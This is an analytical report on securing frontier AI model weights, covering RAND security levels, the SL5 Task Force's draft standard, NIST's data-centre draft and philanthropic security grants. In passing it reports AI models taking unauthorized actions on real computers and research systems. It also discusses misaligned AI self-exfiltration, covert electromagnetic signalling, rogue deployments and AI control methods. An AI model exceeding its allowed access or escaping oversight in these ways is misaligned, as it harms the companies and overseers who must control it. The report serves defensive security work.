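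She said this was her own estimate. She had talked to people at the companies, so she was better informed than most outsiders, but she was also trying to persuade her audience to support stronger security. Still, her estimate agrees with the forum post that put most companies at level 2 or 3. It would be surprising if companies had done much better, since even Anthropic was promising to stop only non-state attackers and untargeted attacks by states.

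Thiergart also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which RAND's level 2 rules out. As a warning about insiders, she described an engineer who had taken more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, which many people consider a leader in security. Those documents would have been much easier to carry away than model weights, but the case suggests that a company with excellent defences against outsiders can still miss a thief on its own staff.

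The estimate is eighteen months old. The companies have had time to add controls since then, but AI has also made hacking cheaper, so their security levels could have risen or fallen.

### Security as a reason to wait

In the summer of 2026, AI companies discovered that their own models could break into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models did so during cybersecurity tests. In three of them, a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. The company called the incidents "a failure of operational security" as well as a problem with the models' behaviour. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had also paused some training.

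In July 2026, AI agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers without permission. This was part of a wider incident that Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), urged every leading AI company to treat as if it had happened to them. Most of the promises since 2023 had concerned people who might steal a model. Security teams now have to plan for models that misuse the access they need to do their work.

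At the end of September, six AI companies signed a new voluntary agreement with President Trump's White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The audits go further than the 2023 commitments on model weights, because those left companies to judge their own security.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the central passage of the announcement. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It delayed the training mainly to give itself time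 to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that he was also ready to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. The training delay is more relevant to weight security than the release pause, because a model can be stolen as soon as it exists.

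Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It is unclear how many of them, if any, went to work on protecting weights. Security's role in the pretraining delay is also unclear, since Amodei gave two reasons for the delay and did not say whether security alone would have been enough.

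One LessWrong reader asked whether the delay had set Anthropic back as much as it seemed to. The company might have finished training one generation of models and already planned to spend the time and computing power on later stages of their development, in which case it would have lost little by waiting. Another reader thought a false claim about the delay would be too risky, because an employee would probably expose it. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders would need to see the original training schedule to know how much Anthropic gave up.

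Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. New shareholders had an interest in fast progress, although some may also have liked the reassurance.

In Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue, Coral predicted that a security adviser would lose every argument about cost and delay. But security was at least part of an argument that won at Anthropic in 2026. The company's chief executive also publicly admitted that its protections were not yet good enough for the model it wanted to build, which few companies would do. Still, Anthropic made the decision itself and could reverse it. Neither the July 2026 policy nor the laws in California and Europe required Anthropic to reach a set level of weight security before it began training.

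## The SL5 Task Force and its standard for data centres

In 2024 RAND said that no company could reach security level 5 (SL5), its grade for systems that might withstand attacks by the most capable states. In March 2025 a small group called the SL5 Task Force set out to make SL5 achievable. Its leaders were Lisa Thiergart, formerly of MIRI, and Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that brings together policymakers, technical experts and companies.

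Thiergart said in May 2025 that the group wanted American AI companies to be able to adopt SL5 within three years. It did not try to persuade them to adopt it straight away. A company would prepare the parts that take longest in advance, then turn on the full protection when it decided this was needed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that last step should take three to six months.

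### Members and money

The task force had about 40 participants in May 2025. By March 2026 its technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. A separate group of executives advised the task force. It has thanked people including OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though this does not mean that they endorse the results.

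Open Philanthropy had failed to hire one such expert in 2018. The task force needed only part of each person's time, so its members could keep their jobs and salaries. They also knew which measures their colleagues would refuse to work with.

The funders of the task force's first year are not public. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Thiergart once attended, the task force has since become its own organisation, Security Level 5, with her as chief executive. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which assesses applications on behalf of donors, recommended giving Security Level 5 $439,000 in general support. Of this, $405,000 was to come from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Good Ventures, and $34,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

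That was about 0.7 percent of the $63.64 million the fund expected to distribute in the round. It would pay for very few engineers, so the organisation either has other donors or relies heavily on unpaid work by its members.

### Filling in the government's blanks

The task force published the first version of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft, version 0.1. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security requirements, or "controls".

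Many of the catalogue's controls contain blanks because NIST wrote them for all kinds of organisations. An overlay fills in the blanks and adds guidance for one setting, while the catalogue's text still applies. In the examples below, a "Red Zone" is a hardened area that contains every computer with access to the protected models.

| Subject of the control | NIST's catalogue | The SL5 overlay |
|---|---|---|
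| Double-door entrances that admit one person at a time | At places the organisation chooses | At every way in or out of a Red Zone |
| Mixed suppliers | For parts the organisation chooses | Two encryption devices from different makers on every link between sites |
| Repeat background checks | As often as the organisation chooses | Every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs, every 13 for the most sensitive |

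High-security organisations already use the catalogue, so their staff can see at once what SL5 would add. The draft has 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families. Eleven controls deal with networks and communications, and nine with suppliers. The draft is uneven, because for ten of the 43 controls the added guidance is mostly an instruction to apply another NIST publication about supply chains.

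The standard also lacks many ordinary security measures, most of which Thiergart and colleagues plan to take from the Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information. They began with buildings, hardware and staff because a company has to plan these years ahead.

The draft standard requires an AI chip to control access to its own memory, so that an intruder who has taken over the rest of the computer still cannot read the model. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for this, and the protections that chip makers sell generally do not cover physical attacks. Manufacturers have to design such features into a chip before production starts, so a company that first asks for them in 2028 will probably not have them by 2029, the later of the task force's two target years.

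The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. Red Zones have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Metal shielding stops radio signals from escaping. The racks that run the protected models get a second layer of shielding, partly because an advanced AI might send messages by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware.

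Staff posed a harder problem. Thiergart had said in 2025 that government clearances were too slow for AI companies, and that the companies could not replace the many foreigners in their technical teams. The task force therefore designed a private substitute for clearances, with five levels of sensitivity. Everybody fills in a questionnaire modelled on the government's, and people in the two highest levels are also interviewed. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and nobody may be there alone.

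Thiergart and colleagues doubt this is enough, because a company can only use sources legally open to it. They list the question first among their unsolved problems and suggest the government may have to help. They also ask whether an inspection means much when the company's own security chief certifies the building, as the draft allows.

### One control, from threat to cost

The catalogue's control on exfiltration, SC-7(10), requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test its defences as often as it chooses. The draft's version of the control is much more specific.

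The standard's threat model covers RAND's top class of attacker, who may well get past the outer defences unnoticed. It also covers theft by an employee, or by a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out, although this first version has no measures designed only for AI.

The requirement therefore has to hold even if nobody detects the theft. The company keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. As at RAND's level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. The draft does not specify the limit, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take.

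If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the company wants copying them to take at least a year, it would have to limit outgoing data to about 63 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 16,000 tokens per second, enough for about 300 AI agents that each write 50 tokens per second.

The draft is mainly for a company whose models do most of its AI research, and such a company might want to run many thousands of agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save capacity. The company could delete a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or do more of the processing inside. The protected model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for weaker models elsewhere on the network to carry out.

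The standard would also make training harder, because AI companies have begun to train one model at several sites at once. Each enclave must be in a single facility, with no direct network link to any other enclave, and anything too large for the limit must be moved on encrypted storage devices. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, describe how Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together almost in real time.

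Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training "may prove infeasible" under their rule. They suggest exchanging updates once a day by carrying storage devices between sites, but call the idea speculative. They would reconsider the rule if someone showed that encrypted long-distance links could withstand attacks by a state.

The company would also lose customers for the protected model. In 2025 Thiergart had said it was an open question whether companies could keep running models for users at SL5. Her team's draft allows no publicly accessible systems on the protected network, whereas RAND had made an exception for copies in commercial use. Thiergart and colleagues argue that by this stage the most valuable use of a model will be the company's own research. That may be true, but a company that pays for its chips with subscriptions would find it hard to reserve the model for research. The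 draft does not estimate any of these costs.

### Other routes to a secure data centre

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, wanted the government to take charge. Nevo's 2025 paper, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a two-to-three-year national programme under the White House. It would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into important AI systems, using tools that no commercial tester has.

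Nevo's plan for buildings starts with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale sites would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories. Involving the government from the start would resolve some of the task force's doubts about vetting and inspection. It would also make AI companies dependent on government sites for their most valuable work.

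Others argued for a standard without aiming at SL5. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, called for one that would begin with current best practice and become stricter in phases. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI* on 25 February 2026, about a month before the task force's draft. It compared the most widely used security standards with the way companies train AI and found that the standards were not designed for AI training.

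One gap concerns checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that a company saves to resume training after a fault. Ordinary standards treat backups as a safety measure, but a thief who steals a checkpoint has a portable copy of the model. Common monitoring tools also cannot keep up with the traffic between AI chips. The foundation recommended overlays on SP 800-53, the same method the task force chose.

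RAND has also gone beyond its original list of measures. Its researcher Jair Aguirre gave a talk entitled "RAND SL3 Standard" at a workshop in July 2026, but little else about that standard is public. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most leading companies were already close to SL3, so they could use such a standard much sooner than one for SL5.

Some work at RAND favours an alternative to overlays. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". They preferred a special-purpose building with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which philanthropists helped to fund, describes a similar design and says it can be built now with proven technology. But fixed software suits a site that only runs finished models, whereas the SL5 draft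 has to accommodate researchers, who change their code all the time.

### What NIST took from this work

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST began work on them. Its draft publication SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, opened for public comment on 27 July 2026. The draft builds on NIST's earlier guidance on supercomputers and compares AI data centres with those machines to identify additional threats.

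The NIST draft's 50 references include neither RAND's study of model weights nor the SL5 standard. Four months after the task force published its standard, Guo and Tomlinson wrote that AI data centres lacked established standards. Some of their ideas overlap with the SL5 standard, such as limiting how fast data can leave high-security sites and counting AI agents among possible insiders. These ideas are common enough that NIST could have reached them independently.

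The two drafts also cover different subjects. Guo and Tomlinson deal with the computing environment and recommend measures such as logging users' questions, checking every request for access and requiring a person to approve critical actions. They leave the security of buildings, suppliers and staff to a related project, and these are the areas where the task force has done the most.

NIST heard from the people behind the philanthropically funded work at a workshop on 22 and 23 July, which it organised with the military's supercomputing programme and announced in *Securing AI Data Center*. According to NIST's agenda, Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay, and her colleague Luis Cosio presented a companion set of rules for buildings. Aguirre and another RAND researcher spoke in the same session as Thiergart, as did Guo and Tomlinson. Guo and Tomlinson's draft came out four days after the workshop,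 too soon for the talks to have shaped it much.

So far, the task force has borrowed more from the American government than the government has from it, since it built its standard on official rules. That could help the task force later, because Guo and Tomlinson intend to use NIST's security overlay for supercomputers in their future guidelines, and NIST could add controls from another overlay without much rewriting.

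### Who would go first

The main objection to SL5 is that it would slow research so much that no company would adopt it alone. Its supporters accept much of this. Nevo described American AI companies as being in a "race to the bottom", in which a company that invests heavily in security falls behind. Thiergart said that dividing up information as strictly as most American government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

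They answer that preparing for SL5 is different from adopting it. Nevo argued that developing the tools does not in itself slow anyone down, and that the government could later require companies to use them or reward those that did. The task force also tried to make SL5 easier to adopt. The standard's strictest rules apply inside the Weight Enclaves, where every program needs testing and approval. On the rest of the protected network, AI models can write and run experiments in confined machines without a full human review.

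This works well for research and prototypes, which are fairly cheap and which every company can share. It works less well for buildings, because a company has to pay for a shielded data centre years before it knows whether it will need one, so somebody still has to spend money while rivals do not. Thiergart suggested that the government could offer cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a given security level. A RAND report, partly funded by gifts from Open Philanthropy, compared ways of getting companies to act together, including state enforcement and an industry consortium.

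Thiergart also gave companies a selfish reason to act. A rival country that has caught up no longer needs to steal a model, but it can still gain by sabotaging one. If AI is speeding up its own development, a company that loses a few weeks to sabotage might never regain its lead. Unlike many of the harms from theft, that loss would fall on the company itself.

The argument is strongest when automated research is close, which is also when a slowdown would hurt a company most. By then it may be too late to start building the data centres. The Institute for Security and Technology thought AI would probably reach that stage before SL5 was ready unless there was a change of course.

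## The security grants of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy

AI companies have little reason to pay for SL5 years before they need it, so some of the early work depends on outside money. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has made security grants since about 2021. Its published grants for protecting AI systems total roughly $19 million, or $34 million including tests of how well AI can hack. Both totals are small next to its other spending on AI. In 2026 it began looking for people who could run much larger security projects.

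### What the grants paid for

One of the earliest grants went to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, where Gary McGraw planned to classify the known attacks on machine learning and look for weaknesses in how such systems are built. Open Philanthropy's AI team hoped this would help advance machine learning security, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research*. In 2021, Open Philanthropy also supported the AI Security Initiative at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley for its work on AI standards, which cover much more than security.

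The largest grant for protecting AI went to the OpenMined Foundation, which makes PySyft, a program for studying data without copying it. Outside testers sometimes need close access to a model, and sending each of them the weights would create more copies for thieves to steal. Good Ventures describes the grant as support for using PySyft and secure enclaves (sealed-off areas of a processor) to evaluate leading models. Testers could run their tests inside the enclave and take away only the results.

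Daniel Kang at the University of Illinois received a grant to pursue a similar goal with zero-knowledge proofs. Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* explains that these proofs could let an AI company and an outside tester both verify information about a model without revealing its weights. Zabel and Muehlhauser had suggested this kind of cryptography in 2019 for agreements between rival developers.

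In February 2024, Open Philanthropy funded Pattern Labs (now Irregular), a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's study on securing model weights. According to Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs — Technological Risk Mitigation*, the funding was for software and analysis to reduce "the security risks of advanced and emerging technologies". That could mean protecting AI models, measuring how well they hack, or both.

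Open Philanthropy gave the University of Oxford a much smaller grant, $264,666 over two years, for research on how governments and AI companies could work together on security standards. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government announced that Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, would help lead the research.

Open Philanthropy also paid for benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI models can do. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records a grant to a team led by Percy Liang, which created a hacking benchmark called Cybench. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) counts Cybench among the funder's successes because developers and government institutes now use it to test models before release.

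The other hacking benchmarks had similar aims. Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* covers a joint project with New Foundry, and its *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* describes a project to test models on every stage of a cyberattack. Kang received two grants for hacking benchmarks, listed in Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Foundation* and *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. The University of Maryland and a group called Straumli received one each.

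A benchmark can lead to better security where a company's safety framework ties its protections to a model's hacking ability, as Google DeepMind's does. But a company that has made no such promise can see a high score and leave its security unchanged.

All seven benchmark grants came from open calls for tests of AI abilities. For these grants, Open Philanthropy only had to decide that hacking was one of the abilities worth measuring. The descriptions of the OpenMined and Pattern Labs grants mention no open call, so Open Philanthropy's staff probably found those recipients themselves.

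### Two ways to add up the grants

The total depends on which grants count as security. A narrow total includes grants for protecting AI systems, examining models without exposing their weights, and training people to do this work. A broader total also includes grants for the hacking benchmarks and general support for Palisade Research, which studies how advances in hacking, deception and persuasion could contribute to an AI catastrophe. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* and Longterm Wiki (2026) each list one Palisade grant.

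Neither total includes grants based on their titles alone. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists $8.3 million for the "AI Security and Stability Program" at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Counting this policy programme would increase the narrow total by almost half.

| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Counted in | Listed by |
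|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | Berryville Institute, attacks on machine learning | $150,000 | Both totals | Longterm Wiki |
| 2021 | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, AI standards | $25,000 | Neither | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 to 2025 | RAND, six gifts with several uses | $32 million | Neither | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| After September 2023 | OpenMined, secure enclaves | $10,943,400 | Both totals | Good Ventures |
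| January 2024 | University of Illinois, hacking benchmarks | $800,000 | Broad total | Good Ventures |
| February 2024 | Pattern Labs, security software and analysis | $6,800,000 | Both totals | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | Palisade Research, general support | $1,680,000 | Broad total | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2024 | Stanford University, Cybench | $2,937,000 | Broad total | Good Ventures |
| July 2024 | New York University, hacking benchmark | $2,077,350 | Broad total | Good Ventures |
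| September 2024 | Wavefront Security, services for nonprofits | $206,464 | Neither | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably early 2025 | University of Illinois, zero-knowledge proofs | $615,000 | Both totals | Longterm Wiki |
| April 2025 | Daniel Kang, hacking benchmarks | $265,000 | Broad total | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | Palisade Research, general support | $1,843,463 | Broad total | Good Ventures |
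| June 2025 | UC Berkeley, hacking benchmark | $3,390,000 | Broad total | Good Ventures |
| Various | Three security training programmes | $405,169 | Both totals | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Undated | University of Oxford, protecting AI from theft | $264,666 | Both totals | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | University of Maryland, hacking benchmark | $1,721,079 | Broad total | Good Ventures |
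| Undated | Straumli, hacking benchmark | $400,000 | Broad total | Open Philanthropy |

The narrow total is about $19.2 million, 93 percent of which went to OpenMined and Pattern Labs. If Pattern Labs used its grant mainly to measure hacking, the narrow total falls to $12.4 million. The broad total is $34.3 million, or $30.8 million without Palisade.

Open Philanthropy made two other borderline grants. It gave the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity another $200,000 in 2024 for AI risk frameworks, and it gave the research group Rethink Priorities $154,801 for AI governance work focused on security features in hardware. Adding these two grants, along with the 2021 standards grant and the Wavefront grant, would raise either total by less than $0.6 million.

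The gifts to RAND could change the narrow total much more. Counting all six would raise it to about $51 million, but some of that money had nothing to do with security. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, lists RAND's Meselson Center and the centre's report on weights among the work that the funder's past security grants supported. Some of the funder's money therefore reached the centre that wrote the report, but the amount is unknown.

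The advertisement also names Heron, the initiative that trains security professionals, without giving an amount. The totals are minimums because they leave out grants like this and any that the funder chose not to publish. Nearly all of the money they count came after September 2023, more than five years after Open Philanthropy first tried to hire a security expert.

### Security's share of the AI budget

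The funder's other AI grants grew much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field. The funder was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

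Even if every security grant except Berryville's dated from 2024 or 2025, the narrow total would be only 3.7 percent of the AI commitments for those two years, and the broad total 6.6 percent. These percentages are rough because the latest dated grant in the table is from June 2025 and the Pattern Labs grant came from a wider programme on global catastrophic risks. The true share could be higher, but security would rank among the funder's main AI interests only if the funder had left out many large security grants.

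Coefficient Giving's budgets do not show a separate amount for information security. An open call for AI governance proposals lists "cybersecurity for model weights" as one of several examples under a single heading, which commits the funder to very little. The team responsible for security grants awarded over $140 million in 2025, but its work also includes policy advocacy, strategic research and tests of AI models. A separate team for technical AI safety made more than $150 million of grants that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

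The biggest grants of 2026 had other purposes too. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, more than eight times the narrow total, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received $68 million over three years.

A third large grant is harder to classify. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped develop "AI control", a set of methods for getting useful work from a model that might be trying to cause harm. If AI control counts as security, this grant would triple the broad total. The methods resemble how a company guards against a dishonest employee, with limited access, monitoring and checks by someone else. But Redwood works mainly on how AI models behave, and most of its research has little to do with preventing the theft of model weights.

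Open Philanthropy acknowledged in October 2025 that much of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from it and Good Ventures. A subject that its staff overlook can therefore be underfunded across the whole field. It also admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants, even though it already had much more expertise in that work than in security.

### The post of security grantmaker

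Coefficient Giving advertised for an AI information security grantmaker in 2026, eight years after the first search. Luke Muehlhauser, who had co-written the 2019 appeal for security careers, led the team that was hiring. Applications closed on 24 May.

Coefficient Giving listed a wide range of security work, including protecting model weights and training methods, defending against sabotage, and addressing weaknesses in the equipment and software that AI companies buy from others. It would also support secure ways for outsiders to inspect models or check that countries are keeping to an international agreement. Such inspections and checks would make security useful to people who want to supervise AI companies.

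This job should be easier to fill than the one in 2018. The earlier recruit would have advised grantees and seen their secrets, whereas a grantmaker finds promising projects and decides whether to recommend funding them. "Program officer" is also a familiar title in philanthropy. Under the general requirements for the hiring round, which covered many other jobs, candidates did not need technical expertise, and the description of the security post added no requirements.

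Pay could still be a problem. The round's standard salaries for grantmakers ran from $151,800 at the most junior level to $319,500 at the most senior. The top salary is near the bottom of the range Anthropic has advertised for an application security engineer, so an experienced engineer would probably have to take a pay cut to become a grantmaker. Someone from a government or a think tank might not, but might find it harder to tell whether an engineering proposal would work.

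Appointing one security grantmaker could make a large difference to the field. Coefficient Giving said that its grantmakers for global catastrophic risks were each responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and that many handled far more in their first year. A security grantmaker who only matched that average would spend more in two years than the narrow total. The funder has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the main investigator. This helps subjects with a specialist on staff more than those without one.

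It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving filled the post. In its update on AI and biosecurity later in 2026, it announced that it had hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington but did not mention a security specialist. It also said that lack of staff time was the main thing preventing it from doing more.

### An incubator for security founders

Coefficient Giving has also started paying people to work out which security organisations should exist. Its *Navigators Incubator* supports people who want to take charge of a neglected problem, and the first group works on securing advanced AI. Participants research a problem for six months to two years, then propose a project. Ideally, each proposal includes a founding team and a plan to grow to $10 million or more.

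That is more than twenty times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026 for the organisation that grew out of the SL5 Task Force.

Several of the terms deal with obstacles that Open Philanthropy met in 2018. Coefficient Giving aims to match a participant's current salary up to an unspecified "generous cap". It also pays for computing power and other research costs and offers advice from specialists. Participants can work from home and travel for about one week every three months. They can apply alone or in teams of up to three. Supporting three engineers who each earned $300,000 would cost $900,000 a year before expenses, more than twice as much as the three training grants.

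Each project proposal that comes out of the programme goes through Coefficient Giving's normal grant process, so funding is not guaranteed. Participants can also start a company. Coefficient Giving would take no stake in it but could introduce them to investors. Others might set up a team inside an existing organisation or take a job. An engineer who leaves a secure position still takes a risk, but two years of income makes it much smaller than the one Zabel and Muehlhauser warned about in 2019.

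Coefficient Giving wants applicants who have protected national security systems, researched attacks on AI models, or worked in security at an AI company or large cloud provider. Having thought deeply about existential risk is only "nice to have". Navigators looks for security experts who might come to worry about catastrophe, whereas in 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser mainly addressed people who already worried about it and might learn security.

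### Chaver's shortlist

The incubator takes most of its problems from Chaver's *AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, which began as a personal view but has since become part of the funder's plans. Chaver chose five problems by comparing their importance with the attention they were getting:

- **Protecting models from theft and tampering.** This includes the weights, the algorithms behind them, and attempts to alter a model secretly.
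- **Controlling who can use dangerous abilities.** A model that can help design a vaccine may also help design a weapon, so its owner needs reliable ways to give some users access and refuse others.
- **Verifying the use of computing power.** Governments might want to check that a large data centre is obeying a law or an international agreement without learning everything it does.
- **Using AI workers that nobody fully trusts.** This is the AI control research that Redwood helped to start.
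- **Dealing with rogue deployments.** An AI system might run without its owner's permission or supervision, and somebody has to prevent this, notice it and respond.

For Navigators, Coefficient Giving now lists tampering as a separate problem and has added "disconnected model safety", which means preventing catastrophic uses of models that no AI company is running, such as stolen models. This work could still help after a theft, when stronger defences around the original weights would be too late.

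Chaver left out some popular subjects, including tests of AI's hacking abilities. She thought they were important but already had fairly good access to money, talent and attention. By that standard, the $11.6 million Open Philanthropy spent on hacking benchmarks went to an area that no longer needs priority. That is a good reason to measure the funder's contribution to neglected security work by the narrow total, though the grants may have made sense in 2024, when there were fewer such tests.

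Chips that can report their location would help governments notice when chips have been smuggled abroad. This is Chaver's clearest example of an idea passing from research to technical work and then into use. The think tank IAPS promoted the idea first, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned it, and Nvidia then developed it as a feature.

The example shows that the route can work, but this idea had some advantages over the others on the shortlist. One company dominates the market for AI chips, and the American government already wanted to control where the chips went. A new way to isolate model weights, for instance, would have to suit several AI companies with different systems, and their researchers might resist it.

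Chaver thought the research stage was in the best condition, with several policy organisations that could take on more people. However, many of their proposals had no technical organisation outside the AI companies to develop them. She suggested nonprofit laboratories whose technology anyone could use, consultancies that build prototypes, and start-ups that sell security products. Start-ups have to persuade customers early, which helps with adoption, but customers may want something far weaker than SL5.

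Open Philanthropy had already put most of its security money into technical work. OpenMined writes software, and Chaver cited Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) as an example of a useful start-up. Much less of the narrow total went to standards and other ways of getting companies to adopt the results of that work. Chaver found gaps there too, including too few industry meetings and too few technical standards ready for use in legislation.

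### Who counts as working on AI security

Chaver estimated that about 120 people, or 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, worked on the five shortlisted problems combined. On average, each person spent between a third and half of their working time on them.

Across AI and security more widely, the number of people working in each area varied greatly. Chaver estimated that 150 to 200 people were helping to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and 120 to 150 were working on the security of code written by AI. He estimated that 150 to 200 worked on "epistemic security", which includes ways to identify AI-generated images and prove that digital evidence is genuine. Each of these areas had at least as many people as the whole shortlist, while research on recognising and reporting incidents had only 5 to 10.

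These are rough counts of contributors, not full-time jobs, and the figure for any one area could easily be wrong by half. But the gap is large enough to support her main point that areas with ordinary commercial or government customers attract more people than the shortlist does.

The 40 to 60 full-time equivalents are not directly comparable with the 2019 forecast of demand for more than 25 experts. Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted how many experts employers would want in jobs focused on catastrophic risks, including biological ones. Chaver counted people who had already contributed to five AI problems. Her count included some policy researchers and machine learning specialists, whom the 2019 forecast would have left out, but excluded vacant jobs, which the forecast included.

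The figures also depend on whether security teams at AI companies are counted. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2 percent of its employees were in security or related roles. At that rate, a company with 1,500 employees would have 78 people in such roles, more than Chaver's full-time total. But she counted only people who had significantly advanced the field with existential risk in mind, and much of a company's security work is routine, such as replacing passwords and checking laptops. The 2019 forecast was probably too low, but Chaver's estimate is not enough to determine by how much.

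### The case for funding the shortlist

Chaver's main argument was that few other people would do this work. She thought that protecting computer systems from rogue AI, in particular, was very unlikely to attract anyone outside the AI safety community. The incidents of summer 2026 probably weakened that argument, because they gave every leading AI company a direct reason to work on the problem. Philanthropists may still need to fund research that the companies want but would prefer someone else to pay for.

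She also argued that security problems are well defined and that engineers already have many techniques for solving them, so people who join the field can make definite progress, while much other AI safety research is speculative. This is true of individual measures, since an engineer can show that a network limit works or that a known attack no longer succeeds. It is less true of the final goal, because the security field has no reliable way to measure how secure a whole system is.

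Security work is also useful even if alignment research fails. If companies build dangerous AI before they know how to give it safe goals, they will need to restrict what it can reach and who can use it. Most security methods do not depend on exactly how the AI works. A technique for reading the inner workings of today's language models might be useless for a different design, but any AI needs computers, and engineers can control access to those.

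The five problems also have a lot in common. The same isolated network can obstruct a spy, a terrorist group or a misaligned AI, and an engineer who finds one problem impossible can move to another without starting again. This makes it less risky for a funder to support people before anyone knows which solution will work.

### Objections to funding it

Chaver listed several objections without answering them individually, including that a superintelligent AI would get past any protection, so people should work only on its goals. Arbital made a similar point about locking an AI in a bunker. The objection is convincing for an AI far more capable than everyone defending against it. But companies will use many weaker systems first, and may need them to help with alignment research. Ordinary security work can also prevent mistakes like the contractor's in 2026, which helped Claude models reach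 real computers. Protection against human thieves would remain useful too.

A second objection is that good security is impossible in practice because it costs too much or attackers can persuade people to help them. The objection is serious for SL5, which could slow research so much that companies refuse to adopt it. Cheaper measures are easier to justify. For example, a two-person rule means an attacker has to deceive or bribe both people. A company can also make theft rarer without stopping every attack.

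Other parts of AI safety may be even smaller than security and just as important. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that its biggest constraint was people, so security grants compete with those areas mainly for the time of grantmakers and founders, rather than for money as they would under a fixed budget. There is little competition for security experts, because someone who has spent ten years protecting cloud systems has a clear advantage on the shortlist and would need a lot of retraining to study the inner workings of neural networks.

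The objection about power is harder to answer, because it applies even if the work succeeds. If a company built AI that could do the work of thousands of researchers and protected it so well that nobody could copy it, the company's lead over competitors could grow until neither they nor the government could restrain it. If the government controlled the AI, a small group of officials might gain the same advantage over everybody else. A rival country that expected to fall permanently behind might attack the data centres while it still could. Weaker security would make each of these outcomes less likely by letting others obtain the technology.

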